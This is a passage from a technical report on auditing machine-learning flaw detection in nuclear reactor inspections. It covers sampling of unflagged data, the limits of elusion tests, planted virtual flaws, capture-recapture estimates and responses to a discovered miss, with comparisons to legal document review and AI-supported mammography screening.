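But 80 percent is probably too high, because it was the assumed rate for all flaws, and an audit needs the rate for flaws the model missed. In the earlier example, where the model's and analyst's misses had a correlation of 0.3, the same analyst found only 28 percent of the unflagged flaws. At that rate, a clean sample of 300 is consistent with up to 350 missed flaws. If there were two missed flaws, reading all 9,800 regions would give only a 48 percent chance of finding at least one. If s is below 78 percent, no sample is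 large enough to raise that chance to 95 percent.

A plant can measure s, the share of flaws in the sample that reviewers catch, by adding known flaws that resemble the faint or unusual ones the model is likely to miss. It then has to divide its estimate of missed flaws by s, so when s is 80 percent, each flaw found in a 3 percent sample counts as about 42.

Having the first analyst read 300 new regions is better for finding misses than having a second analyst read the same 300. Doubling the sample doubles each flaw's chance of being found. An independent second reading raises an s of 80 percent to 96 percent, which is only a fifth higher. A poor s improves proportionally more, from 28 to 48 percent, but still does not double.

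### Reading more where misses are likely

A simple random sample does not use the scores the model gives to unflagged regions. Many missed flaws probably score just below the threshold, so an auditor can divide the unflagged regions into groups, or strata, by score and read a larger share of the high-scoring groups. Suppose the analyst reads the 980 highest-scoring unflagged regions and a random 2 percent of the other 8,820, or 176 regions. The total is 1,156 regions, which take about 13.5 hours to read.

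The two groups cannot simply be added together, because a flaw in the first had a 100 percent chance of being in the audit and a flaw in the second only 2 percent. The standard remedy is to weight each find by the inverse of its selection probability:

estimated missed flaws = sum of 1/π over the flaws found,

where π is the chance that the audit would include that flaw's region. A flaw among the top 980 counts as 1, and a flaw from the 2 percent sample counts as 50. If the analyst finds three of the first kind and one of the second, the estimate is 3 + 50 = 53 missed flaws, and the model's detection rate is 6 out of 59, or 10 percent. Had the random draw left out that one region, the estimate would have been 3 missed flaws and a rate of 67 percent.

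Over many audits the errors average out, but a single audit will usually underestimate the number of missed flaws and occasionally overestimate it greatly. If the 2 percent sample contains a missed flaw, the plant should treat that as a reason to read the remaining regions, and should not report the estimate of 53 as a count.

Whether stratifying helps depends on where the misses are. If five of six missed flaws are in the top 980 regions and one is elsewhere, the stratified audit is certain to include a flaw, while a simple random sample of 1,156 regions has a 53 percent chance. If all six are elsewhere, the stratified audit has an 11 percent chance, while the simple sample still has 53 percent. The stratified audit also gives a weaker guarantee about the low-scoring group. If it finds no flaws, that group could still contain up to about 150, more than the 98 that could remain after a clean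 simple sample of 300.

This is why an auditor should never drop the 2 percent sample and read only near the threshold. In the earlier model of scores, sound regions averaged 0, ordinary flaws 3.7 and a new type of flaw 1, all with a standard deviation of 1, and the AI flagged regions scoring above 2.05. The top tenth of unflagged regions would score between about 1.2 and 2.05. That band contains 88 percent of the missed ordinary flaws but only 33 percent of the missed flaws of the new type.

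The new type is also the greater danger, since the model misses 85 percent of it and only 5 percent of ordinary flaws. If the model scored some type of flaw exactly as it scores sound metal, the band would contain only about a tenth of those flaws, the same as its share of the data. An auditor who reviewed only that band might find a few borderline flaws, conclude that the threshold was slightly too high, and never learn that the model was passing a whole class of cracks with high confidence.

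Unsupervised models, which learn without labelled examples, might catch some of these confident misses. ENIQ notes that such models could flag anomalous signals even where no data from known flaws exist. A plant could use one to rank the 8,820 low-scoring regions and have the analyst read the few hundred most anomalous in full. Every other region still needs some chance of selection, because only the random part of the audit can reveal a flaw that both models miss.

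### The elusion test and its critics

The elusion test is the closest established precedent for auditing unflagged data. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic legal discovery, explains that when relevant documents are rare, a random sample of a whole collection has to be very large to include enough of them for a useful estimate. The elusion test samples only the discarded documents, which avoids rereading those that reviewers have already judged, but relevant documents are even rarer among the discards.

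Lawyers differ on which documents belong in the null set they sample. In Deal Genius, according to Sidley, it consisted of documents that matched no search term and documents that people had read and rejected. Elsewhere, it includes only documents that nobody has read. Sampling only unread documents cannot detect reviewers' mistakes, and most of the criticism concerns this narrower test.

*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) compared the elusion test with a broader test during a real Irish lawsuit. Ten barristers searched 169,000 documents for material that answered ten requests. The software kept giving them the documents it ranked as likely to be relevant and learned from their decisions. They were to stop when fewer than 5 percent of the documents were relevant in three consecutive batches of 200. The barristers then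 carried out an elusion test on a sample of the unread documents. An independent reader later judged the same sample, and also read blind a larger sample that included documents the barristers had accepted, rejected and never seen. The table shows the estimated share of relevant documents that one commercial tool had found, for the six requests with all three results.

| Request | Blind sample of all groups | Elusion test, original readers | Same elusion sample, independent reader |
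|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 24% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 42% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 55% | 91% | 40% |

The original readers' elusion test overstated the result by 16 to 36 percentage points for five of the six requests and understated it by 14 points for request 4. O'Halloran and colleagues attribute these errors to samples that are too small when relevant documents are rare, to the test's assumption that every document the reviewers accepted was relevant, and to reviewers who want to finish and know they are not supposed to find anything. They also object that, in collections with many relevant documents, even finding many missed ones barely lowers the estimate. That objection is weaker, because a search that has found most of a large number of relevant documents has done well.

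The estimates in the last column fell for requests 5 and 9 but rose for requests 3, 4 and 7, so bias in the original readers doesn't fully explain the changes. If those readers had been ignoring relevant documents in order to finish, an independent reader should have found more of them and produced lower estimates. A few judgments can change an estimate substantially. For request 9, if the sample had the typical 2,395 documents, each relevant one would represent about 70, and roughly 20 disputed documents would account for the fall from 91 to 40 percent. Independent reading is still a good rule, but it doesn't make an estimate based on a few relevant documents reliable.

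A more basic problem is that the test cannot measure errors in documents that people have already read. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest describes a hypothetical set of 5 million documents. Reviewers accept 250,000, reject 750,000 and never see the other 4 million.

| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Implied relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
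| Accepted | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Rejected after reading | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

An elusion test uses only the last row and counts all 250,000 accepted documents as relevant, which gives 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76 percent. Using all three rows gives 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37 percent. A law firm's study of June 2026 found a similar gap in practice. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that 24 reviewers working with an active-learning tool found 64 percent of the relevant documents in a set of 45,004. Forrest notes that the elusion test on the same review had put the figure at 100 percent, because the sample of discarded documents contained nothing relevant. The missed documents were ones that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected.

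Some of the critics have interests of their own. Grossman and Cormack, who are among O'Halloran's co-authors, developed the rival tool that did better in the Irish comparison, and Forrest has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. Courts have nonetheless accepted the main argument. Forrest cites two recent cases, one against Uber and one over insulin prices, in which judges rejected validation by elusion sample alone. Both courts required a design from an earlier case about chicken prices. ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost* describes it as 500 accepted, 500 rejected and 2,000 unread documents mixed into one blind set.

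An inspection should audit its dismissed flags as well as its unflagged data. Suppose an inspection reports six flaws, rereading all 194 dismissed flags turns up two more, and the sample of unflagged regions implies another four. The model flagged 8 of the 12 flaws, or 67 percent, but the inspection reported only 6, or 50 percent. Auditing only the unflagged data would give 6 of 10, or 60 percent, which is neither the model's detection rate nor the inspection's.

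Plants should not adopt the legal standard of success. The peanut farmers' order describes an estimate of 70 to 80 percent as consistent with an adequate review, though not proof of one, while a qualified nuclear procedure has to find every flaw in its test. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about what is relevant, but a crack either exists or does not, which gives readers of inspection data one advantage.

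### Whether inspection programmes require a sample

No published inspection programme appears to require auditing a random sample of unflagged data. In its 2021 practice, ENIQ proposes monitoring the false-call rate instead, and its 2026 methodology has no sampling rule of its own. In EPRI's proposed qualification test, candidates read only the flagged regions. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* covers validation and human oversight, but its published summary does not mention sampling unflagged data.

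Individual plants or inspection companies may have such a rule in unpublished procedures. The omission is easier to defend for reactor heads than for most other inspections, because a sample small enough to preserve the time saving would rarely include one of the few flaws that a good model misses. Flaws in castings or composite skins are common enough for a modest sample to measure the detection rate, so the omission is harder to defend there. Even at a nuclear plant, a few hours of blind reading per outage could reveal a gross failure, such as a model that fails to flag a common type of crack.

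## Finding misses with planted flaws, second readings and later evidence

Where real flaws are too rare for random sampling, a plant can insert flaws at known positions, compare two independent searches for the same flaws, or check old recordings for flaws that were discovered later.

### Planting flaws in plant data

Virtual flaw software starts with a scan of a real crack, usually in a mock-up. Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues (2019), in *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning*, explain that the software compares this scan, point by point, with a sound area. The difference is the crack's signal, which the software can insert somewhere else. In simplified form,

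planted data = sound data + k × (flawed scan − sound scan).

If k is 1, the planted signal is as strong as the original. If k is 0.5, it is half as strong and imitates a smaller crack. The software can also change the flaw's length and depth.

However, to imitate a small crack, the software has to do more than weaken the signal from a large one. In the earlier time-of-flight example, the signal from a crack tip 9 mm deep arrived after 5.2 microseconds. The signal from a tip 5 mm deep would arrive after 4.5 microseconds, so the software also has to shift the signal earlier. To imitate the gap that an inner-surface crack leaves in the lateral wave, it has to remove some of that wave's signal.

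What the test measures depends on where the plant inserts the flaws.

| Where the flaws go | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| In the scan, before the model runs | The share the model flags (a) and, once analysts have reviewed the flags, the share the whole arrangement reports (P) |
| In regions that analysts receive as flagged | The share of flagged flaws that analysts accept (h) |
| In the unflagged regions of an audit sample | The audit analyst's detection rate (s) |
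| In a full review with flags shown, but with no flag on the planted flaw | The share of unflagged flaws that analysts find (u) |

Inserted flaws test the model only if they are added before it runs. The software has a record of where these flaws are and can count the flags itself, so a plant could repeat the test at every outage without using any analyst time.

*Guidance for Performing Probability of Detection Analysis for Nuclear Power Component Inspections* (Meyer and Holmes, 2022) cites a minimum of 60 flaws from a US military handbook. If the model flags 54 of 60, its estimated detection rate is 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 80 to 96 percent. The plant should decide in advance how many misses will trigger an investigation. Seven would be reasonable, because a model that flags 95 percent of such flaws would miss three of 60 on average and would miss seven or more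 only 3 percent of the time.

These figures assume 60 different cracks. If the plant makes m copies of each source crack, the effective number of flaws is roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where n is the number planted and ρ is the correlation between the model's results on copies of the same crack. With six source cracks, 60 planted flaws and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 11. Planting 600 copies of the same six cracks raises it only to 12. The plant therefore needs more source cracks, and making more copies is almost no help.

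The detection rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real flaws the model has missed. If the detection rate is a and the model's flags uncovered F real flaws, the expected number of misses is F(1 − a)/a. With six real flaws found and a detection rate of 90 percent, the expected number of misses is about 0.67. The estimate holds only if the planted flaws are as hard to detect as the real ones.

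### Keeping planted flaws out of the official record

Airports have used planted targets for years. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was artificial and lets the screener check the bag again without it. Supervisors use the results to estimate how often each screener detects a threat.

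An airport screener looks at every bag, so the results measure how well people perform. In flag-only review, the most important planted flaws are the unflagged ones, which no analyst sees, so the software has to record them as misses itself. The airport method also needs a large library of images, because screeners learn to recognise images they see repeatedly. Analysts would probably also learn to recognise planted flaws made from only six source cracks.

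Mistakes with planted flaws could be serious at a nuclear plant. A planted crack left in the report could lead to the repair of an undamaged tube, and an analyst might dismiss a real crack as a planted one. The simplest safeguard is to test only the model, on a copy of the scan, after the official analysis, so that analysts never see the planted flaws.

Testing the analysts during an inspection requires stricter controls:

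1. Staff lock the original recording and plant flaws only in a copy.
2. Someone outside the analysis team keeps the list of planted positions.
3. Analysts treat every indication as real until that person reveals the list.
4. Before signing off, the analyst rereads those positions in the original, because a planted signal may have covered a real one.
5. A second person checks that every planted flaw has been removed from the report.

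Planting also makes flaws more common. Adding 10 flaws to a head that averages 1.56 makes them about seven times as common, so the test may overstate how well the same analysts perform when flaws are rare. If the plant adds flaws at every inspection, the result will apply to its normal work, and the practice may help analysts stay alert.

### Testing a model on the kind of flaw that trained it

For cracks around the tube, EPRI's developers had only virtual flaws to train the penetration model on. If a plant audits the model with cracks made the same way, the audit mainly measures whether the model recognises the kind of image it was trained on.

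Suppose the model flags 98 percent of virtual cracks around the tube but only 60 percent of real ones. In an audit with 60 virtual cracks, it would flag about 59. The audit would give the same result if the model flagged every real crack, or none of them. EPRI's mock qualification is better evidence, since the model flagged every crack around the tube in those specimens. Some of those flags may have been accidental, however.

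Virtual flaws are most useful for training when real examples are scarce. Tyystjärvi, Virkkunen and colleagues (2022), in *Automated defect detection in digital radiography of aerospace welds using deep learning*, found that virtual flaws improved a model's performance on under-represented flaw types even when the data set was large. But this means developers are most likely to rely on virtual flaws for the types where a plant has the fewest real examples to check against.

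Virkkunen and colleagues' own experiment shows how circularity can affect a comparison between a network and human inspectors. They made 20,000 training and validation images from scans of three fatigue cracks, 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 mm deep, in one stainless steel pipe. The trained network outperformed the inspectors on test images derived from the same three cracks. No inspector would have had comparable practice on those cracks, so the result does not show that the network would also outperform them on a fourth crack.

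In *The Effect of Different Flaw Data to Machine Learning Powered Ultrasonic Inspection*, Koskinen, Virkkunen and colleagues (2021) tested how well a model detects types of flaw it was not trained on. They scanned six flaws in a weld between dissimilar metals and made thousands of variants. A model trained on all six found every flaw in a test set of new variants and made no false calls. A model trained only on variants of a 6 mm solidification crack consistently missed a machined notch of the same size. Koskinen and colleagues warn that results may be too optimistic when the training and test flaws are of the same type.

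A model can also learn to detect the insertion instead of the flaw, for example from a slight seam around the planted patch. Both teams guarded against this by also copying patches of flaw-free data to new positions, so that a seam no longer indicated a flaw. An auditor can do the same. If the model normally flags 2 percent of flaw-free regions, it should flag about four of 200 such copies. If it flags 40, it is probably responding to the insertion, and the plant should discard the audit's detection rate.

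### How realistic virtual flaws are

In the largest test described here, an international exercise that Meyer and Holmes report, 12 teams read 12 simulated files containing a total of 66 virtual flaws, all made from a small number of real ones. The teams detected flaws much better than teams had in earlier trials with physical specimens, but Meyer and Holmes do not consider the results realistic.

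A likely reason is the quality of the source scans. The people who scanned the original flaws knew where the flaws were and could adjust the procedure to get the clearest signal. An inspector searching for an unknown crack would probably record a weaker signal. Meyer and Holmes therefore recommend source signals of the quality expected in a real inspection, including some from cracks that are difficult to detect. A second exercise in 2021 and 2022 used more representative data and more small flaws, but it took inspectors much more effort, and fewer took part.

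Simulating flaws on a computer avoids the need for a physical crack but introduces other errors. PNNL's research for the NRC found that transducers with nearly identical specifications produced noticeably different sound fields in steel, whereas a simulation assumes an ideal transducer. Koskinen and colleagues trained a model on simple simulated notches from 1 to 6 mm high and tested it on flaws scanned in a mock-up. The model made 131 false calls and repeatedly missed even some of the largest flaws. A more detailed simulation might have worked better.

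Koskinen and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people could not tell simulated signals from real ones. Asking experienced analysts whether planted flaws look real is therefore a weak check, because they can mistake a simulated signal for a real one even when it differs from a real crack's signal in a way that affects a model's output.

Physical evidence is more persuasive. Kemppainen and Virkkunen, both of the company Trueflaw, propose a procedure that uses measurements of cracks found in service to show that the flaws in a qualification are representative. For virtual flaws, a plant could ask an organisation that did not train the model to supply new source cracks and insert them with different software. The plant should also scan a few physical cracks of each dangerous type and check that the model flags them about as often as it flags their virtual copies.

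### A second reading of a share of the components

A second reading can reveal a real crack that is already in the recording, which planted flaws cannot do. The plant selects some components at random, and an analyst reads their recordings in full without seeing the flags. Reading eight tubes, about a tenth of a head with 78 penetrations, takes about 12 hours.

A different algorithm can screen the whole head much faster. If it flags another 2 percent of the data, an analyst working at the pace of EPRI's field trial can review those flags in about five hours. The algorithm should differ from the first in both method and training data, because two models trained on the same virtual flaws are likely to miss the same real ones.

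Comparing two searches can also give an estimate of what both missed. Biologists developed the method, called capture–recapture, to count wild animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then catch another group. If 80 percent of the second group have marks, they infer that the first catch included about 80 percent of the population.

Suppose the algorithm's flags lead to 18 confirmed flaws, and an analyst who reads everything independently finds 15. Twelve flaws appear in both sets.

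| | Found by the analyst | Missed by the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the algorithm | 12 | 6 |
| Not flagged | 3 | Unknown |

Together they have found 18 + 15 − 12 = 21 flaws. The algorithm flagged 12 of the analyst's 15, so its estimated detection rate is 80 percent. If 18 flaws are 80 percent of the total, the total is

18 × 15 / 12 = 22.5.

An estimated 1.5 flaws escaped both readings. You can also get this figure by multiplying the number of flaws only the first reading found by the number only the second found, then dividing by the number both found (6 × 3 / 12 = 1.5). With counts this small, a 95 percent interval for the total number of flaws runs from roughly 21 to 25.

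Someone has to confirm each indication before it enters the calculation. If one of the analyst's three extra indications is a false call, the total found drops to 20 and the estimate to 21. Both searches must also cover the same data. If the analyst has read only eight tubes, the calculation must leave out the flaws the algorithm found in the other 70.

### Shared blind spots

The calculation assumes that the two searches miss flaws independently. Suppose the head also contains 10 cracks of a type that neither search can detect. These cracks change none of the counts, so the estimate stays at 22.5 even though the true total is over 30.

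The error can be large even when every flaw has some chance of detection. In the earlier example of 1,000 flaws, 100 left faint signals. The model flagged 950 flaws and the analyst found 800, including 787 that the model had also flagged. The estimate is then

950 × 800 / 787 = 966.

They had found 963 between them, so the estimate implies about three shared misses. In fact there were 37.

Separating the flaws by signal strength corrects the estimate in this example. Among the faint flaws, the model flagged 50, the analyst found 26 and 13 were in both sets, which gives 50 × 26 / 13 = 100, the true number. This works because the model's and the analyst's misses were independent within each group. In a real inspection, nobody would know all the characteristics that make a flaw hard for both readers to detect, and no grouping can account for a type of flaw that neither ever detects.

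A plant can at least show how much its conclusion depends on independence. Let θ be the odds ratio, which is 1 when the misses are independent and greater than 1 when the same flaws escape both searches. The estimated number of shared misses becomes 1.5θ. With θ at 4, it is 6, and the total is 27. In the example with faint flaws, θ was nearly 14. The two-way counts alone cannot reveal θ, so the plant should give a range of estimates and treat 22.5 as closer to a minimum than to a best guess. (The estimate can be too high if the two searches are good at different flaws, but that seems less likely when both read the same recording.)

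This method is also limited by how rare flaws are. At 1.56 flaws per head, a plant operator would need about 13 heads to get 21 flaws to compare, and a full second reading of those heads would take about 1,600 hours. Steam generators suit the method better because two parties already analyse the same tubes independently, so comparing their results needs no additional reading.

### Old recordings, retired parts and leaks

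When inspectors find a flaw at a later outage, they can check the old recordings to see whether it was already there. Reviews of old data revealed the misses at Shearon Harris and Palisades. If a model screened the recordings, reviewers also have to establish whether it flagged the flaw, which would mean that the analyst dismissed the flag. If the model didn't flag the flaw, its score for that region shows whether the flaw was just below the threshold or looked like sound metal.

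To guard against hindsight, the plant can mix the old file with similar files from sound tubes and ask analysts who don't know the history to read them. If most of them report the crack, it was detectable and the original review missed it. If none of them report it, the scan or the inspection technique may need to change.

Such reviews are possible only if the plant keeps its data. *Evaluation of Manual Ultrasonic Examinations Applied to Detect Flaws* (Anderson, Diaz and Doctor, 2012) studied the missed cracks at North Anna, where the manual examinations had left essentially no data to review. The plant should archive the complete recording, including the parts the model did not flag, along with the model version and its scores.

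The plant can look for earlier misses by running each new version of the model on the archived scans. This takes little effort, and an analyst can then read the regions that only the new version flags.

Destructive examination gives the most certain answer because technicians can cut the metal open and look. Besides the nozzle from the scrapped head, PNNL examined a reactor vessel made for a cancelled plant. Schuster, Doctor and Heasler first measured the vessel's flaws without damaging it, as they report in *Characterization of Flaws in U.S. Reactor Pressure Vessels*. In a second volume, Schuster and colleagues validated the density and distribution of flaws in the weld metal.

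That vessel never operated, so it could show the flaws welding leaves but not how cracks develop in service. Retired heads are more relevant, but they are radioactive and become available only after years of use. To learn about misses, technicians have to cut at randomly chosen unflagged places as well as flagged ones. A retired head is also not an independent test if the model was trained on its scans, and EPRI used scans from retired vessels to develop its model.

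A leak is clear evidence of a missed crack, or of one that grew faster than anyone expected, but it comes after the inspection has failed at its main purpose. The absence of leaks is only weak evidence that no cracks were missed. If a fleet has 10 missed cracks and each has a 5 percent chance of leaking before the next inspection, there is a 60 percent chance that none will leak.

### What breast screening can measure

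Later evidence is best measured in breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results of MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They define an interval cancer as a primary breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years of the last one.

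Interval cancers are an imperfect count of misses. Some were visible on the screening images, but others were too small to see or had not yet developed. The count can also leave out missed cancers that grow slowly, because they may cause no symptoms before the next screening. Still, it includes cancers in women whose screening found nothing, and it does not require anyone to reread their images.

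The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every examination, or to screening with AI. The software scored each examination for cancer risk. One radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest scores, so at least one person still read every image. The radiologists could also see the AI's scores and, on higher-risk images, its marks. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) gives a 44 percent reduction in reading, which fits this design because it would leave about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2.

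HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard screening, or about 82 cases against 93. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes this as a 12 percent reduction, but with so few cases the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. The trial's formal conclusion was only that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning that any increase in interval cancers was unlikely to exceed a limit set in advance.

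The trial also measured sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening detected. epocrates reports 73.8 percent for standard screening, which had 93 interval cancers, so screening detected about 262. ICT&health reports that detection was 29 percent higher with AI, which would be about 338 cancers. With 82 interval cancers, sensitivity with AI was therefore 338 / (338 + 82), or about 80 percent. Screening with AI detected about 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so many of the additional cancers may be ones that would not have caused symptoms within two years.

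MASAI is good evidence that software can replace many second readings without a large increase in misses. It does not support flag-only review, because a radiologist could still find a cancer that the AI had scored as low risk. The closest arrangement in inspection would have one analyst read every tube with the flags shown and a second analyst read only the tubes with high scores.

Inspection programmes would also struggle to repeat the measurement. In the earlier examples, flag-only review missed about 0.15 flaws per head. At that rate, a programme would need about 600 heads to accumulate 93 misses, and every missed flaw would have to come to light during the follow-up.

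### Comparing the methods

The methods have different blind spots, so a plant gets more from combining them than from doing one thoroughly. It can test the model with planted flaws at every outage and use second readings to look for real flaws unlike the planted ones. Later evidence is a slow check on both.

| Method | Cost | Delay | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted virtual flaws | Low once the plant has the software and enough source cracks. Testing the model takes almost no reading time | Minutes to hours | Flaw types nobody planted, and differences between virtual and real cracks |
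| Second reading by a person | About 90 minutes per penetration | Hours to weeks | Flaws that both the model and the analyst miss, and components outside the sample |
| Second reading by another algorithm | The software, plus a few hours for its additional flags | Hours | Flaws that both algorithms miss |
| Later evidence: old recordings | A few hours per discovered flaw, plus storage | Usually one or more outages | Flaws that nobody has discovered yet |
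| Later evidence: retired parts | Very high | Years or decades | Conditions and flaw types absent from the retired part |
| Later evidence: leaks | Potentially an accident and a long shutdown | Until a crack goes through the wall | Every crack that has not yet leaked |

### What to do when a miss comes to light

The plant first has to repair the component or show that it can operate safely with the flaw. It should also preserve the recording, the flags, the scores and the reading log before anyone reruns or updates the software. Investigators can then determine where the inspection failed. A crack that left no usable signal in the recording points to the scan or the technique, a dismissed flag points to the analyst's judgement, and a visible crack that was never flagged points to the model.

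If the model failed to flag a crack it was qualified to detect, the plant should suspend flag-only review and return to full readings, because a frozen model is likely to miss similar cracks wherever it is in use. One miss does not prove that the model's average performance has declined, since a model with a 95 percent detection rate will occasionally miss a flaw. For a crack smaller than the procedure's detection target, it may be enough to record the miss and look for others like it.

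The next task is to reread similar unflagged data. Analysts can start with the same part of the tube, the same probe set-up and the same kind of weld, then use the model's scores to extend the search. In the earlier model of scores, if the missed crack scored 1.5, about 5 percent of the sound regions would lie between that score and the threshold of 2.05. Reading those regions would take five or six hours in a head with 10,000 regions. If the crack scored 0.5, about 29 percent would lie in that range, and reading them would take 34 hours. If the score were even lower, analysts might as well read the whole head.

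They should then reopen earlier inspections that used the same model version, including those at other plants. The vendor therefore needs to keep a list of every site that has that version, and should be required to notify them all.

Existing rules support much of this response. In the United States, the NRC's quality assurance criteria require plants to promptly correct conditions adverse to quality. For significant conditions, plants must also find the cause and prevent a recurrence. An unflagged crack would normally go through this corrective-action process, and the investigation should cover both the software and the decision to leave data unread.

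Section XI of the ASME code separately requires, broadly, that when inspectors find a flaw that exceeds the acceptance standards, they examine more parts of the same kind during the same outage. If those also contain unacceptable flaws, they must examine the remaining similar parts. This works well when the original sample was too small, but it may fail when the screening model is at fault, because a model that also screens the additional scans can miss the same type of crack again. Analysts should therefore read these scans in full. On a reactor head, inspectors may already have scanned every penetration, in which case they can usefully extend the search by reading the rest of the recordings.

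Once the developers know the cause, they can add the missed crack to the training data and submit a new version for qualification. The qualification body then needs to test that version on other physical cracks of the same type, unknown to the developers, and should repeat the tests for the older types. After the new version passes, each plant that used the old version should run the new one on its archived scans and have an analyst review every new flag.
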